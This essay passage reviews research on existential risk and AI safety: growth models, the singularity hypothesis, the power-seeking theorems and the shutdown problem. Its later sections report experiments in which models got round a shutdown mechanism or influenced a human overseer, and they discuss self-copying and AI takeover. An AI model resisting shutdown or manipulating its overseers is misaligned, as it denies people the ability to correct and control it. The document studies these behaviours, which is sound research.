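Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad complained that neither explained how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk, so he tried to supply the details. If the world united politically, for example, a government that had looked after 5% of the world's people would look after all of them. It would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, but cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. This isn't a strong reply, because risk need not fall in proportion to a government's reasons for reducing it. A world government would have no rival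 to fight a nuclear war with, so unity might remove some dangers altogether. But Thorstad was right that nobody had shown such unity to be likely.

Others hope that settling space will make humanity safer. Settlements on several planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord put the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century. Pessimists worry mostly about engineered pandemics and AI, and Thorstad doubted that a few colonists on Mars would stop a system able to take over the Earth. Distance might protect a civilisation spread over many stars, but such a civilisation is probably thousands of years away. Thorstad set aside the possibility that advanced AI itself will end the peril, a possibility that depends partly on the singularity hypothesis.

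The reason he took most seriously came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, whose paper on economic growth joined GPI's series in 2020. Aschenbrenner divided the economy into a sector that produces consumer goods and one that produces safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, they care less about an extra television and more about staying alive, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve after a similar claim about pollution and income. Even in this original version, Aschenbrenner allowed that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if growth raised risk strongly enough and returns to research diminished rapidly.

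Thorstad objected that technology, rather than consumption, drives the risks that worry pessimists. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system able to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

### The revised growth model

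Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that technology raises risk directly. Society can give up some of its potential consumption for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production process. While people are poor, they give up nothing, and the risk rises with each advance. Beyond a certain level of wealth, they give up a growing share, and the risk falls even though technology keeps advancing. This happens even if society discounts the future by 2% a year and so cares little about distant generations.

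The result depends on two conditions, and humanity has a chance of surviving man-made risks for ever only if both hold. First, it must be possible to reduce risk by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If it isn't, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero. Second, each doubling of consumption must add less to well-being than the doubling before. The second condition has some support in economic research, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed the first, and Thorstad's worry about dangerous safety technology now applies to that assumption.

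In their simulation, risk is 0.1% a year today, starts to fall in about 25 years, and leaves humanity with a 65% chance of surviving. They chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is an illustration, not a forecast. With these settings, the formula for the long-run decline gives a fall of only about 0.4% a year, so the risk takes more than 170 years to halve. Reaching Thorstad's 0.01% a century would take well over a thousand years. A period of peril that long looks almost hopeless in his table because the table assumes a steady 20% followed by a sudden drop. A lower risk that keeps shrinking, even slowly, can leave good odds of survival.

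Trammell and Aschenbrenner also found that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's odds of survival, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. In the simulation, a sudden jump of ten years' technological progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Faster progress may help or hurt if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than having them, and it can lower the odds if policy is bad enough. Shulman and Thornley's work suggests that policy is far from the best available.

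A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, had already raised the more basic problem that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear can persist however rich they become. If rivalry is the main cause of risk, international agreements matter more than wealth, and a model with a single planner leaves out that cause.

### How much probability is enough

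Thorstad showed that the case for the time of perils hypothesis is weak, but even a small chance that it is true can greatly raise the expected value of reducing risk. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that extinction risk falls from 20% per century to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, which is 160 times its value in the simple model. Even a 1% chance of the fall gives about 1.7v. The hypothesis contributes less than the simple model only if its probability is below about 1 in 1,600.

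The 2022 version of Thorstad's paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis "probably false". The published version says only that it is not well supported. Both judgements are compatible with a 10% chance that the hypothesis is true, so Thorstad needs a further reason to give it a tiny probability, or to ignore small probabilities of large gains. But the smaller the probability his opponents rely on, the lower the later risk has to be, and the more their case resembles the fanatical gambles that many people reject.

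Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, extended the model. Arvo Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* on the value of reducing extinction risk measured time in years instead of centuries and let the duration of a project's effects vary. It covered four patterns of risk and five patterns of growth in value. A project that cuts risk by one part in 10,000 for five years was worth between about 0.0005 and about 55,000 years of the present world.

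The time of perils produced the highest values only when combined with growth in value. Compared with constant risk, it made the project about 18 times as valuable with no growth and about 160,000 times as valuable with cubic growth. Adding a second dangerous period later lowered the value by only about a fifth, so the case for reducing risk can hold even if high risk returns. David Bernard's "Charting the precipice", from the same Rethink Priorities series, examined how far the case for prioritising existential risk depends on the time of perils.

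### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

Thorstad's other paper on the subject, "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", criticised other researchers' published calculations. The working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), mostly set aside the time of perils and argued that these calculations treat risk and population wrongly.

One mistake is to treat extinction as a risk that humanity faces only once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, and calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. But humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach the full 10^16. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, it would have to keep the risk in each century below about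 two in a million. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require making the world about 100,000 times safer than pessimists think it is, and keeping it that way.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that a project does not reduce. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their three models, the cost was $18–50 per year of life saved, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to $7,100–20,000. When he also assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk only in this century, it rose to $35,000–100,000. Some governments would still pay that much, but the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

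This example favours Thorstad's conclusion more than it should. It combines a total risk of 20% with a biological risk of at most 0.014%, and few pessimists think biology is such a small part of the danger. Another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models puts biological risk at 0.5–2% per century. With both of Thorstad's corrections, the cost in that model is $250–1,000 per year of life. That is still less cost-effective than the best charities, but by a much smaller margin.

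Thorstad's remaining complaint was about how longtermists estimate future population. They often work out how many people a planet or galaxy could support and assume that roughly that many will live there. But birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and many demographers expect the world's population to decline after this century. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate of the number of future people was 10^14, several thousand times as many.

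Thorstad also altered Tarsney's model so that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on. The risk below which preventing catastrophe beats health spending then fell from about 1.3% per century to about 0.15%.

The population argument is less secure than the one about background risk. It assumes that fertility will stay at 1.66 children per woman for thousands of years, which is also a guess, and a small group with high birth rates could eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad left digital minds out of his estimates, but acknowledged that they might be far more likely than humans to multiply to the limit of their resources. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously can still accept very large estimates of the future population.

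### Is extinction a special case?

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Gustav Alexandrie, who was at GPI, and Maya Eden used standard population models to question whether preventing extinction does more good than preventing smaller disasters. They found that other projects can also have lasting benefits and can be at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

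The philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Alexandrie and Eden explained in a later summary that the usual longtermist argument assumes the population would at least partly recover from the smaller disaster. If it did not recover at all, a war that killed 99% of people would also make every later generation 99% smaller, and would destroy almost as much of the future as extinction.

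The same applies to less extreme cases. If a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity and numbers never recover, preventing it saves a tenth as many future lives as preventing extinction. A disaster of that size is probably far more than ten times as likely as extinction. Europe's population recovered from the Black Death, but at that time food and land limited its size. If culture and personal choice now determine family size, survivors may have no reason to have more children. Alexandrie and Eden's result supports the longtermist concern with future people but weakens the case for treating extinction as a separate priority.

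### Who used these arguments

The time of perils hypothesis became a standard part of the debate, including among people who disagreed with Thorstad. In slides for an economics conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cited his point that the hypothesis had received surprisingly little defence given its importance, and presented their model as a defence of it. Alexandrie and Eden's paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in August 2025. The forum post *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* summarised the chapter for effective altruists.

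Some effective altruists went further than Thorstad. The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* used his claim that the probability of very large effects falls quickly with their size to argue that the benefits of preventing near-term extinction probably fade within decades, as those of health programmes do. It also noted that Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes counts no benefits from existential risk projects after the year 3023. That cutoff limits the value of the far future about as much as a high background risk does, but there is no evidence that Thorstad's work prompted it.

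Economists working on technological risk have discussed the growth model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discussed Aschenbrenner's counterintuitive case for speeding up growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of advanced AI, Growiec and Prettner considered the existential risk Kuznets curve and noted that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk it predicts.

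In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a revision in which they concluded that the rate of technological progress that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), called the paper required reading. Another commentator used it in *AI acceleration* to argue that faster AI development is the solution to AI risk. That goes beyond what the model supports. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that going faster could either raise or lower the risk from dangers that come from development itself, and their slides give building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of such a danger.

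## The papers on artificial intelligence

When Thorstad examined the time of perils hypothesis, he set aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the peril. His separate paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), addresses the assumption behind that possibility.

### Could AI improve itself explosively?

The singularity hypothesis goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine more intelligent than any human could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Thorstad granted that AI might approach human-level intelligence, but he disputed the claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within eighteen months and then continues toward infinity.

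Fast growth often stops. Thorstad's example was a 1960 model of world population that fitted past data well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

He gave five reasons for doubt. The first is that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need very strong evidence. The other four are about what slows growth down.

Ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expected AI systems doing research to face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

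Bottlenecks can also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Progress also faces physical limits, such as the energy a circuit can take before it overheats.

Finally, extra computing power seems to bring smaller and smaller gains. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear improvements in performance. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so.

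Thorstad then turned to two philosophers who had defended the hypothesis. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, citing the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person would have designed. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He added that Chalmers had confused intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been just as intelligent but designed no computers.

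Bostrom set the rate at which intelligence grows equal to research effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. If intelligence, *I*, doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*. Once the system does its own research, effort also grows in proportion to *I*. The growth rate is then proportional to *I* ÷ (1/*I*) = *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

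Bostrom based the supposition on Moore's law, but Thorstad pointed out that Moore's law fits badly, because the effort behind it was far from constant and a chip with twice the transistors isn't twice as intelligent. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with *I*, the same formula gives *I* ÷ *I*, which means linear growth. Bostrom's other suggestions included larger training sets, faster hardware and a single brilliant insight. Thorstad thought these either fell well short of an explosion or just restated the hope for one.

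### The evidence from 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, now provides the kind of measure Thorstad asked for. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Thorstad could reply that a task twice as long doesn't take twice the intelligence. Still, his claim that performance grows linearly at best looks much weaker than it did in 2024.

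METR's "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) bears on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is evidence that progress is not yet flattening out. But Thorstad's premise is about progress per unit of research effort, and the loss figures don't measure how much that effort increased.

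Google DeepMind's experience fits the premise about bottlenecks better. The laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code ("Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", Decrypt, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", The News International, November 2026).

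None of this can show that fast growth will last through many orders of magnitude, which is the claim Thorstad attacked. He was probably right that its defenders hadn't justified much confidence in it. In his 2022 working paper he called their growth assumptions "implausible". The published abstract calls them "undersupported", a description that has held up better.

A much smaller acceleration could still be dangerous. In a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, one philosopher conceded that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argued that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad had said that anyone arguing for AI risk without an intelligence explosion would need to explain why people should act now rather than leave the problem to better-informed successors, which is much easier to explain in 2026.

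### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The usual argument that advanced AI might have a reason to harm people is instrumental convergence, the claim that power and survival help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek both. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021).

An agent might, for example, end up switched off or in one of two rooms, and value these three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off is best in two of the six possible orders, and a room is best in the other four. With 99 rooms, being off would be best in only one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one choice leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, at least as many ways of shuffling any given rewards among the outcomes favour the larger set as the smaller. Shutdown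 leads to only one future, so it is usually not the best option.

Thorstad criticised these results in a late GPI working paper, "What power-seeking theorems do not show", and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepted the mathematics but argued that the danger requires agents that would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want, and that a preference for keeping options open is much weaker than that. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the further step, that agents with this preference would gather resources at others' expense.

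He also imagined replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. That would be an easy solution to the problem, but if a sophisticated agent would treat being in Dreamland as equivalent to being off, then the number of states available is a poor guide to what agents do.

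His last objection seems the most important. An agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little from how it would act if someone shuffled them, and training doesn't pick values by shuffling. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to allow for training in 2023 by considering only rewards that fit an agent's training. They assumed all of these were equally likely, so an agent could apply nothing it learned in training to new situations. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad compared this to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one.

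A reasonable reply is that the case for concern needs only some powerful systems with bad enough goals, not a majority of all possible systems, and that the theorems do explain why such systems would resist correction. In "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" (2025), Tarsney found some truth in instrumental convergence but doubted that it predicts much without information about an agent's goals. He made an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the ones people worry about most.

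### The shutdown problem

If a powerful AI system turned out to have bad goals, people would want to be able to switch it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about why this is hard.

The first theorem makes six assumptions:

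- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Moving probability between outcomes it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- It plans by working backwards from what it would do later.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

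Thornley showed that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after the button is pressed, it will try to press the button itself.

The obvious solution is an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown. This is difficult if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose it finds earning 5 before an early shutdown exactly as good as earning 8 before a late one. It must then prefer earning 9 before a late shutdown to earning 5 before an early one, so a slight improvement in its prospects gives it a reason to avoid early shutdown. In the abstract of an earlier version, Thornley noted that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button.

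### An agent that won't pay to stay on

Thornley proposed giving up completeness to solve this. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), a working paper from GPI's last summer, suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. A POST agent prefers earning 9 to earning 8 if it shuts down at the same time in both cases. It has no preference between any early shutdown and any late one, so it chooses between them at random.

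In the real world, an agent's actions only change the chances of an early or late shutdown. Thornley proved that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+. An agent that follows Neutrality+ works out how well each option would go if shutdown came at each possible time. It adds up these values for each option, ignoring how likely each time is, and takes the option with the highest total.

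Suppose an agent will run for either one day or ten. It can leave its shutdown button alone or give up one unit of value to block it.

| Option | Value if it runs 1 day | Value if it runs 10 days | Chance of 10 days | Expected value | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 10% | 2.8 | 12 |
| Block the button | 1 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 | 10 |

An ordinary expected value maximiser blocks the shutdown button, but the neutral agent leaves it alone. Blocking would lose it one unit however long it runs, and it gives no weight to the higher chance of running longer. It still works hard and plans for both an early shutdown and a longer run, as a person might who was certain they couldn't change when they would die.

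The result depends on resistance having some disadvantage for the agent. Thornley and his co-authors assume that for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of complying is better at one possible shutdown time and no worse at any other. This is plausible when resisting means fighting the agent's operators, but less obvious when resistance is a by-product of something useful. If copying itself to another company's servers would let the agent get more done on every day it ran, then under the same rule it would copy itself, regardless of the effect on the shutdown button.

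### Testing it

Thornley, Alexander Roman and three colleagues tried to train such agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. The agent could reach the best coin only in the longer run.

The agent played the same grid 64 times in a row without being able to tell one run from another. A coin of value *c* earned a reward of:

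λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is 0.9, *i* is the number of the current run, *n* is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, *k* is the number of possible lengths and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. Suppose eight of the first ten runs were long. On the eleventh, the multiplier is 0.9³, about 0.73, for another long run and about 1.37 for a short one. The agent does best by varying the length, and since it can't remember earlier runs, it can only do that by choosing at random.

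Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. The table compares agents trained this way with agents trained on an ordinary reward, and includes later tests by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

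| Test | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Neural network (PPO), unseen grids | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Neural network (A2C), unseen grids | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model (Llama-3.2-3B), unseen questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms. The new reward worked on grids the agents had never seen. It also made them better at collecting coins there, perhaps because acting at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

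The neutrality scores slightly overstate how neutral the agents are. In a version where one coin was worth up to ten times as much as the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which Thornley and colleagues took as encouraging. But an agent that picks one length 89% of the time scores 0.5.

The language model only answered multiple-choice questions about a grid, so a more relevant test is whether it would leave human oversight alone. Cullen and colleagues gave the models 100 scenarios in which influencing a human overseer would raise the expected reward. For any given length of run, though, leaving the overseer alone would bring more reward. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the retrained one 47%. That is a large improvement, but Neutrality+ implies that the figure should be zero. A rate so close to half suggests that the model may have learned to choose at random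 between the options, without learning to refuse to give up reward for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues left proper tests of Neutrality+ to future work. A later post about the project, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes training two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the same way.

### Is neutrality worth its cost?

Thorstad doubted that the shutdown problem is as hard as Thornley claimed. He gave the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. He added that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful. A commenter on *The shutdown problem* had made the related suggestion that developers give AI systems the goal of following instructions, including the instruction to shut down.

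Both ideas rely on the agent caring about what people want. Thornley and colleagues proposed neutrality as a backup for when training fails to make the agent care. They argued that neutrality should be easier to instil than good values, because it is simple and anyone can observe how long a run lasts. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a capable system.

Experiments on current models don't settle how likely resistance is. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88–95% of the time. When told to allow it, o3 and GPT-5 got round it 2% of the time or less, but Grok 4 still did so 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by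 explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad read these results mostly as evidence that the instructions were unclear. That seems fair for these experiments, but a safety measure that depends on perfect wording isn't very reassuring.

He also complained that neutral agents forgo large gains. If pressing a button gives an agent more time and many more coins, an ordinary agent presses it, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins are at stake. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out. Thornley answered that agents satisfying Neutrality+ would still be useful in the ordinary sense, because they do their best for every length of time they might have. But an agent that won't sacrifice anything to stop its owners from switching it off also won't sacrifice anything to prevent an accidental shutdown, which makes it unsuitable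 for some jobs.

### Exploitation, growth and ethical treatment

Bales's "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" bears on whether POST agents are possible. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up with what they started with and less money. According to a familiar argument, advanced AI would avoid such traps and must therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility, which an agent with incomplete preferences does not do. Bales argued that this inference fails, which removes one reason to expect training to undo Thornley's work. In "AI takeover and human disempowerment" he asked what it would mean for AI to gain power and humans to lose it, and what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. He did not estimate how likely a takeover is.

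Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek surveyed models of growth in "Economic growth under transformative AI", which joined the series in 2020. In some of these models, AI replaces workers in producing goods, which typically speeds up growth and reduces labour's share of income. In others, it also does research, so technology improves faster and growth rises further. They concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably raise growth and cut labour's share. The models allow for growth far faster than any in history, but whether it happens depends on how completely machines can replace people, so Thorstad's question about bottlenecks applies here too.

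Bradley and Saad argued in "AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment" that if people create AI systems that matter morally, it will be extremely hard to keep humanity safe from them without mistreating them. Safety researchers routinely confine AI systems, deceive them to test their loyalty and alter their values. Doing these things to someone would ordinarily be a serious wrong. The simplest solution is not to create AI that matters morally, but Bradley and Saad thought this might be unrealistic. The argument does not apply to systems that lack moral standing, and nobody knows how to tell which systems have it.

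### Who used the AI papers

The most visible response to this work came from philosophers. The 2025 volume of *Philosophical Studies* includes papers by Bales on exploitation, Thorstad on the singularity and Thornley on shutdown. It also includes a rival proposal by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson for AI whose goal is to be shut down.

The papers have influenced technical researchers, but mostly in shallow ways. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning records of AI agents' behaviour into shutdown tests, cites three of Thornley's papers. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures whether language-model agents pursue power and similar goals, cites both Thornley and Tarsney. These citations show that people who build tests know the papers. The experiments on neutrality engage with the work more deeply, but Thornley, who has since moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,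 co-wrote both papers that report them.

There is no good evidence that an AI laboratory has trained a commercial model to be neutral about shutdown. Google DeepMind's researchers have worked on the same problem, but that does not show they have adopted GPI's answer.

There is even less evidence of influence on economists and AI-welfare researchers. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet for economics working papers, reissued Trammell and Korinek's survey in 2023, which brought it to economists' attention. "Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?" (2025), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, examines the same subject as Bradley and Saad's paper. Researchers are clearly interested in the question, but it is hard to say how much of that interest is due to GPI.
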